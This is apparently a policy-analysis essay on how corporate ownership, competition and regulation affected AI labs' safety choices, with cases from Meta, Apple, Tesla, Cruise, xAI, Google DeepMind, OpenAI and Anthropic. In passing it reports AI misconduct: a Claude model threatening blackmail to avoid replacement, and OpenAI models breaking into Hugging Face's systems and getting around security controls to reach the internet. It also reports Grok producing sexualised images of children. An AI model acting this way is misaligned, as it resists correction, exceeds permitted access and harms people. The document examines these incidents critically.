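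DeepMind went through something similar at Google, but Meta started FAIR itself and has always owned it, so a change of owner can't explain why research gave way to products at FAIR. Zuckerberg made both reorganisations when Meta was behind its rivals, which fits the racing models better.

The change might have made Meta safer in one respect. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that giving models away was safer than keeping them closed, but by July 2025 he was writing that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it gave away. A company can fix or withdraw a model it keeps on its own computers, but it can't take back copies that other people have downloaded. The main attraction of keeping models closed may have been that Meta could charge for them.

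Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The employees who built and trained the chatbots used these rules, a 200-page document with a section on users who describe themselves as children, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. The document set out which answers were acceptable, even if they were not ideal.

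Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta confirmed the document was real and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages mistakes that conflicted with Meta's policies. The next day Hawley (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to Zuckerberg demanding that Meta preserve its records for an investigation. Markey, a Democratic senator who had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, complained that Meta had changed the rules only when the public found out. Meta later retrained its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

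Meta's failure came from rules its staff had approved, not from a skipped safety test. Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025) reports that the legal, policy and engineering teams and the chief ethicist had all approved the document. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests giving safety work to separate staff, but that won't help much if those staff approve bad limits.

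Advertising is an obvious possible motive for letting chatbots flirt, since Meta earns more when people spend longer in its apps and a flirtatious chatbot may keep them there. Habit seems at least as likely an explanation. A social network's staff spend years deciding which users' posts to remove and which to tolerate, and they might write chatbot rules the same way. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, pointed out in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. If habit was the cause, Meta's industry affected its chatbots through its staff's experience rather than its need for advertising money.

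### Apple's delays

In June 2024 Apple showed a new version of its Siri assistant, which it promised would find information in a person's messages and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple advertised the new Siri with that autumn's iPhones but postponed these features in March 2025. Its software chief later said the first version hadn't worked reliably enough.

Apple released AI summaries of phone notifications. In December 2024, one that appeared under the BBC's name falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple promised clearer labels. About a month after the complaint, Apple suspended the summaries for news apps, though no regulator had ordered it to. It brought them back later in 2025 with a warning about errors.

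Selling devices probably made both decisions easier. People kept buying iPhones without the new Siri, so a delay cost Apple fairly little, while an assistant that sent a private message to the wrong person could put customers off the phone itself. But Apple had also advertised features it couldn't deliver, which a very careful company would be unlikely to do. Its reason for delaying Siri, that the product wasn't good enough, also resembles the one DeepMind's engineers gave for the late Gemini 3.5 Pro. Apple's delay is therefore only weak evidence that it did extra safety testing.

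In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those behind a new Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. A device company can buy a model from another company more easily than a chatbot company can, because the model isn't what its customers pay for. This gives Apple less reason to compete in frontier AI, although its payments help Google to do so. Apple still controls what Siri can do on a phone, and some of the processing happens there, but Apple now depends partly on how thoroughly Google tests the underlying model.

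### Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

Tesla has been selling unfinished AI to the public since long before ChatGPT. In October 2016 it began charging customers for "Full Self-Driving", a set of features it promised to deliver later through software updates. The version on sale in 2024 still needed a driver to watch the road, and Tesla had added "Supervised" to its name. Early sales brought in money, and customers' cars supplied training video, so Tesla had two reasons not to wait for a finished product.

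US carmakers certify their own cars, so Tesla could release its software without approval from the road safety agency, NHTSA, which acted afterwards. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because Full Self-Driving could break traffic rules at junctions. That December it recalled two million because Autopilot, its simpler system, did too little to keep drivers paying attention. NHTSA linked Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had misused it, and in April 2024 it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It has since opened investigations into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility and whether it runs red lights.

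Tesla carried out both recalls just by sending new software to the cars, and it went on selling the systems. Lawsuits have not cost it much either. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243m over a 2019 crash that killed a young woman. Tesla was worth about a trillion dollars at the time, roughly four thousand times as much.

General Motors gave up its driverless taxis after an accident. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a start-up that GM had bought in 2016. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. Cruise had not clearly told regulators about the dragging. Its chief executive resigned, and in December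 2024 GM stopped funding the taxis, on which it had spent more than $10bn.

GM looks more responsible than Tesla here, but it had less choice. California requires a permit for driverless taxis and can revoke it. Tesla's customers sit behind the wheel and bear much of the legal responsibility for a crash. GM also gave commercial reasons for leaving the business, including cost and growing competition.

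Waymo, the strongest of those competitors, belongs to Alphabet. In 2025 its own researchers estimated that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after cars drove past stopped school buses.

These cases suggest that a company's experience with crashes doesn't ensure that its AI group will be careful. GM had made cars for a century, but its robotaxi unit still misled regulators about an accident. Waymo has a better safety record, even though its owner, Alphabet, came from advertising. Alphabet was less patient with the chatbots from Google DeepMind, which it also owns. Unlike Waymo's cars, they didn't need a permit, and their launches were much more hurried.

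### xAI's two mergers

Musk's xAI was a standalone lab until 28 March 2025, when it bought the social network X. SpaceX bought the combined company on 2 February 2026, according to the *S-1/A* it filed for its share sale. That deal valued SpaceX at $1tn and xAI at $250bn, Quartz reported. SpaceX has since renamed the lab twice, and it is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

In its accounts, SpaceX treats all three companies as having been under common control because Musk ran them all. Since he was in charge throughout, the case is mainly useful for studying whether a rocket company's money, staff and procedures make a chatbot safer.

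Grok had loose limits before either deal. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Grok had fewer guardrails than some of its competitors and an "Unhinged Mode" meant to give offensive answers. Musk presented the lack of guardrails as a way to make Grok seek the truth.

### The Grok image scandal

In August 2025, months before Grok's image tool caused a scandal, fifteen consumer groups asked the authorities to investigate it. According to Consumer Federation of America (2026), the tool was then in a separate app that made it harder to use photographs of real people. By early January 2026 anyone on X could tell Grok's account to undress a person in a posted photograph, and Grok would publish the result in a public feed.

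xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X over eight days starting in late December, of which about 23,000 showed children, according to a report by The Record (2026) on the states' lawsuits. That is more than 15,000 sexualised images an hour. Almost 30% of the images of children that the group found were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them.

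On 9 January xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics called this "insulting". Musk said that month that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. Later in January xAI added measures to block sexualised images of real people, which reduced the problem but did not end it. *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in February Grok still made such images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented, and that NBC News found more in April.

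SpaceX's purchase of xAI can't have caused the scandal, because the images had been spreading for more than a month by then. The merger with X is a likelier cause, since it put the image tool, the photographs and the audience in one company. But Grok had been available through X since 2023, when xAI and X were still separate companies under Musk, so he could probably have launched the same feature without a merger.

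Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* also linked the images to the pursuit of a larger audience. The allegation fits the earlier experiment on AI races, in which participants who were behind took less care. The company blames the users who made the images, saying in a statement that they had broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

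### Who could stop Grok, and what it cost

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok entirely by mid-January, according to SpaceDaily. In the United States, California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), and then sent a letter demanding that xAI stop. On 26 January, 35 state attorneys general asked xAI to do more, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (2026). In early February, Britain's data regulator opened an investigation alongside its media regulator's, and French prosecutors raided X's offices.

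Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November and New Mexico on 1 December, eleven months after the spread of such material peaked. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that New Mexico named Musk himself as a defendant. The state alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies that Grok tended to produce this material. No court has ruled on these claims.

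Chatbots therefore do have some regulators. Laws on privacy, online safety and consumer protection all gave authorities power over Grok. But xAI didn't need anyone's approval to launch the image tool, and it stayed available in most countries while the authorities investigated.

Apple and Google could also have acted, because most people get apps through their stores. American lawmakers asked both companies to remove Grok and X. In June SpaceX still described removal from the stores as a possibility. A device company could in principle stop a chatbot faster than most governments, but it would be punishing a competitor, and neither company has a duty to protect the public.

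The direct cost to SpaceX looks small. As of December 2025 it had set aside $530m for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That was about 0.03% of the $1.75tn valuation SpaceX hoped for when it sold shares, and about a twelfth of the AI business's 2025 operating loss of almost $6.4bn.

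Shavell's argument gives little reason to expect that the purchase made xAI more careful about harm on this scale. A lab worth $250bn could have paid $530m by itself, so a richer owner did not increase the threat of liability. The purchase would matter more for a catastrophe costing trillions, if courts made the parent pay. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) over the images already names the parent, SpaceX, as a defendant alongside xAI and X.

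Damage to SpaceX's other businesses could cost more than the lawsuits. SpaceX warned investors that it might lose access to some markets because of the investigations, though Reuters noted that it was unclear whether the warning covered the whole company or only xAI. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by X. SpaceX didn't own X at the time, and the two were connected only through Musk. Owning X and Grok may have increased the risk to SpaceX from X's conduct, but that risk existed long before SpaceX bought the company.

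Going public forced SpaceX to disclose more about Grok. In its filing, SpaceX warned that the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode brought "heightened risks", including exploitative images made without consent. American law requires such warnings, which also help protect a company if investors sue later. SpaceX described both modes as giving users flexibility and control, and had not withdrawn them.

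### Who left xAI

*Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced their departures from xAI in one week of February 2026, at about the time of the purchase. The Daily Beast reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, also left that month and was the sixth of the 12 founders to go.

Some former employees blamed the lab's attitude to safety. According to The Decoder, one said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Others objected to their assignments. Herald Business reports that some engineers left after xAI assigned them to Ani, a sexualised companion character, instead of technical projects. Another former engineer claims in a lawsuit that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI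 Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

The accounts agree that xAI had very few safety staff, although people who leave a company unhappily may exaggerate its faults, and Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation. Herald Business reports about six safety staff in late 2025 and fewer since. Orain (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports two or three, compared with dozens at companies like OpenAI. Three people, however committed, could not have tested an image tool for tens of millions of users very thoroughly.

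The purchase may have affected safety through these departures. The Decoder reports that several of those who left were using money from the SpaceX merger to start their own companies. A sale that makes employees rich makes it easier for them to quit, and if those worried about safety are more likely to quit, the lab will have fewer people who object to a bad launch. Outsiders can't tell how many left for this reason.

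### Whether a rocket company's discipline carries over

Musk answered the criticism by saying that "Everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026). This reasonably describes a good rocket factory, where any engineer who notices a faulty valve should speak up. Quartz called the purchase a wager that a highly regulated company could safely adopt "the least regulated kind of product". If the wager succeeds, xAI should start to investigate failures the way SpaceX does and keep a faulty product out of use until it has fixed it.

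SpaceX does this with its rockets partly because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires it. The FAA declared several Starship test flights mishaps, including the twelfth. After a mishap, SpaceX must investigate, and it can't fly again until the FAA decides that the fault doesn't endanger the public and checks any repairs it required. Under a similar rule, Grok's image tool would have stayed off from early January until an outside body had checked the fix. Instead, xAI kept it running for paying customers.

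SpaceX also has a stronger financial reason to prevent rocket failures than to prevent harm from Grok. It told investors that it doesn't usually insure its rockets, satellites or payloads and bears the full cost when it loses them. When Grok makes a sexualised image of a schoolgirl, it costs SpaceX almost nothing unless she or a government sues. Engineers who move from rockets to Grok may bring good habits, but their managers will have less financial reason to insist on them.

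Some of SpaceX's habits could make a chatbot more dangerous. SpaceX develops rockets by flying prototypes, accepting that some will explode, and correcting the design. This works well enough when the rocket is empty and over the sea. A chatbot company that worked this way would leave its users to discover the faults, and xAI came close to doing so with Grok's image tool.

The two kinds of failure also differ technically because a chatbot, unlike a rocket, has some users who try to get around its limits. xAI itself said in its statement that it had to keep adjusting its protections as abusers changed tactics. Experience with computer security or online fraud may be more useful for preventing this kind of abuse than experience with engines.

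By the end of 2026 there was little sign that SpaceX's discipline had reached Grok. The findings by Reuters and NBC News came early, within three months of the purchase, and in June SpaceX said that many of the steps needed to integrate xAI, including new controls and procedures, were "not yet complete". But Oregon and Virginia allege that Grok could still make such images in November, nine months after the purchase, and that it gave users instructions for getting around its limits. If the states can prove this, it will be strong evidence against the idea that the parent company's safety culture spreads by itself.

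### The industry or the chief executive

Musk's influence explains Grok's record at least as well as any of the industries he works in. CNN, citing one source who knew the company, reported that he had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. The lab's attitude was the same when it was a standalone company, part of a social media group and part of a rocket company. In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, but he remained in charge of the rebuilding.

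SpaceX's shareholders can do little about this, because Musk holds a majority of the votes. His pay doesn't obviously encourage caution. He will keep one billion restricted shares if SpaceX reaches certain market values and founds a colony of a million people on Mars, and another 302 million if it reaches market value targets and builds enormous data centres away from Earth. None of these targets concerns harm to users, so they resemble the bonuses for measurable work that Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about, but are much larger.

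But Musk also runs SpaceX's rocket business, which can resume flights after a mishap only when the FAA allows it, and Tesla, which recalls cars under pressure from NHTSA. His companies accept different amounts of risk depending on who can stop them. A chief executive's attitude to risk probably matters most where outside limits are weak, as they were for Grok.

Meta's record makes it harder to blame Musk alone. Meta also let its chatbots produce sexual material involving children, although in text and on a different scale. Like Musk's company, it has a founder with a majority of the votes, owns a large social network and was trying to catch up with OpenAI. Any of these similarities could be part of the cause, and two companies are too few to show which ones matter. Apple, which has no controlling founder or social network, suspended its news summaries after one complaint and a month of criticism.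 But the summaries were also much easier to give up than a feature that was bringing in users.

If xAI got a new chief executive under the same owner, it would help to distinguish Musk's influence from that of SpaceX's business. If Grok's limits then tightened within months while SpaceX still earned its money the same way, Musk would look like the main cause of the earlier, looser limits. A law requiring companies to get permission before restarting a harmful chatbot feature would help to show how much influence regulators have, especially if Meta and xAI both changed their behaviour when it took effect.

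## Standalone and embedded labs facing the same decisions

Nobody knows what DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI would have done under different owners. Comparing several labs that face the same decision at about the same time can partly fill this gap. If the US military offers six companies similar terms within a few months, all six are dealing with the same government, the same rivals and roughly the same technology. If one refuses and five accept, the explanation has to be something that differs between the companies, such as ownership.

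This kind of comparison is limited because the companies differ in their founders as well as their owners. They also watch each other, so a refusal by one changes what the others stand to gain by accepting. The four decisions compared here are well documented mainly because companies went back on promises or disagreed in public. Including decisions on which every lab quietly did the same thing would make ownership look less important.

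### What presses on a lab without a parent

A standalone lab has no older business to fund it, so it needs investors, and they expect growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that proposing even a slight slowdown would pit him against many trillions of dollars of capital. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

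Anthropic's fixed computing commitments to Google and Amazon come to about $30bn a year if spread evenly over the years they cover. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was running at about $33bn a year, so a long fall in sales would soon hurt. But a lab that has just raised money can afford to wait. The $131bn Anthropic had on hand would pay those two bills for more than four years, although its total computing commitments are over three times as large.

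A planned share sale adds a deadline, because the lab wants rising revenue and no missed launches before it sells. Its employees want the same, since they own some of the shares. OpenAI had filed to sell shares in June 2026, but Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Sam Altman ruled out a sale that year. Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. If that was his real reason, he expected public shareholders to make careful work harder. He may also have expected the shares to sell at a poor price.

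Anthropic sold shares in November. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares dipped below their offer price of $83 the following week, then rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced a delay to the next model. Investors evidently didn't punish the delay that morning, but this is weak evidence about investor pressure because Amodei announced several things at once. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, also notes that the delay did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling.

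A lab's dependence on one product may affect safety more than its shareholders do. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis argued that Google could do well without the best model, while OpenAI and Anthropic probably couldn't. Google has demanding shareholders too, but a six-week delay to a Gemini model would barely affect its parent company's financial results. If dependence on one product were the main influence on safety, Anthropic and OpenAI should be the quickest to drop promises and the slowest to pause.

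The table shows what five companies did, with the two that have no parent company first.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause pledge | Weakened in 2026 | Weakened in 2025 | Weakened in 2025 | Danger thresholds never tied to releases | Weakened |
| Model card in 2025 | Same day | 23 days late for one product, none for another | 22 days late | 42 days late | Same day, with little on dangerous abilities |
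| Military use | Refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Opened its models to the US military in 2024 |
| Slowing down in 2026 | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Paused some training | Its chair endorsed a slower pace; no known delay | Musk endorsed a slower pace; no known delay | No known delay |

### Pause pledges

Anthropic made the firmest promise in 2023, when it said its first safety framework required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In its own first framework, published the same year, OpenAI said that only models scoring "high" or below for risk after safeguards "can be developed further", which ruled out more work on any model that scored "critical".

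Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would "put on hold further deployment or development" if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. But the lab also allowed itself to add protocols instead, such as more precise tests, so it could have kept this promise without pausing. In its February 2025 framework, Meta told staff to "stop development" of a model that posed a critical risk they couldn't reduce.

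Google was the first to add a condition about competitors. In its revised framework of February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations in the field did the same. OpenAI followed in April, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

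Anthropic's promise remained in its written policy until February 2026. The new version commits the company to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the companies that weakened their pledges, and its advice to Anthropic and Google DeepMind includes reversing the retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the panel called the changes "moving the goalposts". It also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several panel members share its fears. In their frameworks, three of the companies now explicitly tie their promises to what their rivals do,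 a condition that a less worried panel might have called realistic.

Ownership doesn't predict which companies retreated, and there is only weak evidence that it affected when they did. Google added its condition about two months before OpenAI and a year before Anthropic. Google's lab is embedded and OpenAI is only tied to a cloud company, but two months is too short a gap to mean much. The longer gap, about ten months, is between OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has a parent company.

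Competition, the companies' own explanation, fits the evidence better. The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues implies that a promise to pause whatever the others do puts a lab at a disadvantage if they carry on. Promising to pause only if the others do removes most of that disadvantage, but also most of the protection. If every lab makes that promise, they can all keep it without any of them pausing.

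### Model cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card 22 days later. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the model, so users were exposed to the risks described in the card before it was published. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise that it and other companies had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish information about safety tests.

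OpenAI had done almost the same thing a few weeks before Google. It sold access to deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, for 23 days before publishing the system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Like Google, OpenAI kept its promise by deciding that the promise didn't cover a particular release.

xAI took 42 days to publish a card for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Meta published one for Llama 4 on the day of release, but gave only a short account of its tests for weapons and hacking. Timing matters more for a model that people can download, as they could with Llama 4, because a company can't withdraw it if the card reveals a problem.

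Anthropic published a 120-page system card with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described an experiment in which the model was told that engineers were about to replace it and threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. In April 2026 Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview, although only selected organisations had access to the model.

In the 2025 releases, the lab inside Google and the lab tied to Microsoft published their safety reports late by almost the same number of days. This is evidence against the idea that a parent company causes late reporting. Anthropic's better record may be due to its founders or its customers. It sells mostly to businesses, whose lawyers and security staff want these reports before they sign a contract, while users of free chatbots seldom ask for them. If customers are the reason, a lab's revenue model affects its reporting.

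Google DeepMind's safety practices improved while it remained part of Google. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 with a report explaining how it had tested the model against its danger thresholds and why it had judged the model safe to release. Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. Google also described a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. The forum partly answers the Future of Life Institute's complaint that nobody knows who in the lab can stop a launch, but the answer is weaker if the forum's members report to the executives who want the launch.

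Criticism, the prospect of regulation, or both may have caused the improvement. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. A model card published on launch day is now evidence that a company obeys the law, which any type of owner would want. Differences in the cards' contents and in the tests the labs ran still reveal something about the labs.

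### The Pentagon's terms

Google's position on military work changed while its ownership stayed the same. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its AI principles. Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, justified the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and saying that "democracies should lead in AI development".

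The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. By early 2026 the argument was about which military uses to allow, and the Pentagon wanted companies to accept any lawful use of their models.

Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Altman said he had wanted to calm the dispute and that OpenAI's contract protected the same limits, but he later admitted that the hurried deal had looked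 "opportunistic and sloppy".

Google signed a contract in April 2026 allowing the military to use Gemini on classified networks, and called this a responsible way to support national security. Nolan reports that xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Google's contract contained some restrictions, which Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, publicly dismissed as "meaningless weasel words".

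A parent company would probably sign, because refusing could put its other business at risk. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9bn, and SpaceX launches military satellites. If the Pentagon had designated Google a supply-chain risk over Gemini, the damage could have spread to business unrelated to the lab. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200m, or a little over 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation could also cost it customers among defence contractors, but it had no satellite-launch or government cloud business to lose.

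A parent company with a lot to lose becomes careful about whatever threatens its income. In the earlier numerical example, this made a rich parent more cautious because an accident could damage its other businesses. Here it has the opposite effect, because in 2026 refusing the government threatened the parent's income more than agreeing did.

The main evidence against explaining the choices by ownership is that OpenAI signed, even though it had no parent and no older government business of comparable size. All four companies with a parent signed, while the two without one split. But if ownership made no difference and exactly one of the six was going to refuse, there was still a one in three chance that it would be a company without a parent, so the pattern is weak evidence that ownership mattered.

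Anthropic's refusal was also limited in scope. It kept working with the military on other things, and the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". After reports linked its models to an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not break Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision.

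#### How staff reacted

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Sundar Pichai to reconsider the April deal, but Google kept it. Turner, the safety researcher who resigned over the contract in June, had argued against it inside the company for months and tried to recruit Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, as an ally.

The signatories were about 0.3% of the roughly 190,000 employees of Google's parent, Alphabet. The same number would have been a much larger share of the staff at a lab the size of Anthropic, and a threat to leave would have been more alarming. This puts objectors inside an embedded lab at a disadvantage. Still, Google gave way in 2018, when about 4,000 signatures were also a small share of its workforce. Google had the same owner in 2026, but by then it faced competitors that were signing deals and a government that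 punished refusal, and it had much more valuable technology to sell.

In May, some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to form a union to gain more influence. Nolan calls it the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab and traces it to the removal of the weapons pledge in 2025. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

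Employees at standalone labs objected too. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal in March, and employees of both Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic's limits. No resignation or letter is known to have made either company withdraw from its agreement. OpenAI's staff had overturned their board's decision to fire Altman in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave over it, but neither company's staff was united in 2026.

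### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would be better off if both held back, but each has a reason to go ahead whatever the other does.

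In August OpenAI slowed down again, pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited the July incident and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls to reach the internet.

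Anthropic had also slowed down temporarily by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions by each company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. He argued that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. The heads of two embedded labs and two standalone ones had thus taken the same public position, although Hassabis had already handed over the running of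 Google DeepMind.

Agreeing in public carried its own legal risk. Within about a week, chatbot subscribers sued all four companies, claiming they had illegally agreed to slow down, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports. David Sacks, a former Trump official, instead dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were just an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

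#### Anthropic's delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic needed the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No particular incident had prompted the decision.

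Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. According to 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by January. The willingness to wait longer makes the delay more credible than a fixed six-week break, though Anthropic itself will decide what is good enough.

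*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because, he said, leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if nothing else changed.

The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure gives a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods with existing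 models and use the better methods when the run starts.

A second commitment may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support for Lifland's. They explain that researchers would carry on during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

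Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days almost worthless. He had already compared Amodei's approach to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing to 50, when the driver should stop altogether. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thinks developers can make the technology safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever changed its mind about that. This is a kind of pledge to pause, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe and includes no test that outsiders could check.

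The estimates measure lost time, which isn't quite the same as safety gained. If Anthropic uses six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the benefit could be large even though the model arrives only a few days later. A six-month delay wouldn't help much if the company used the time badly.

#### Why the labs without parents slowed down

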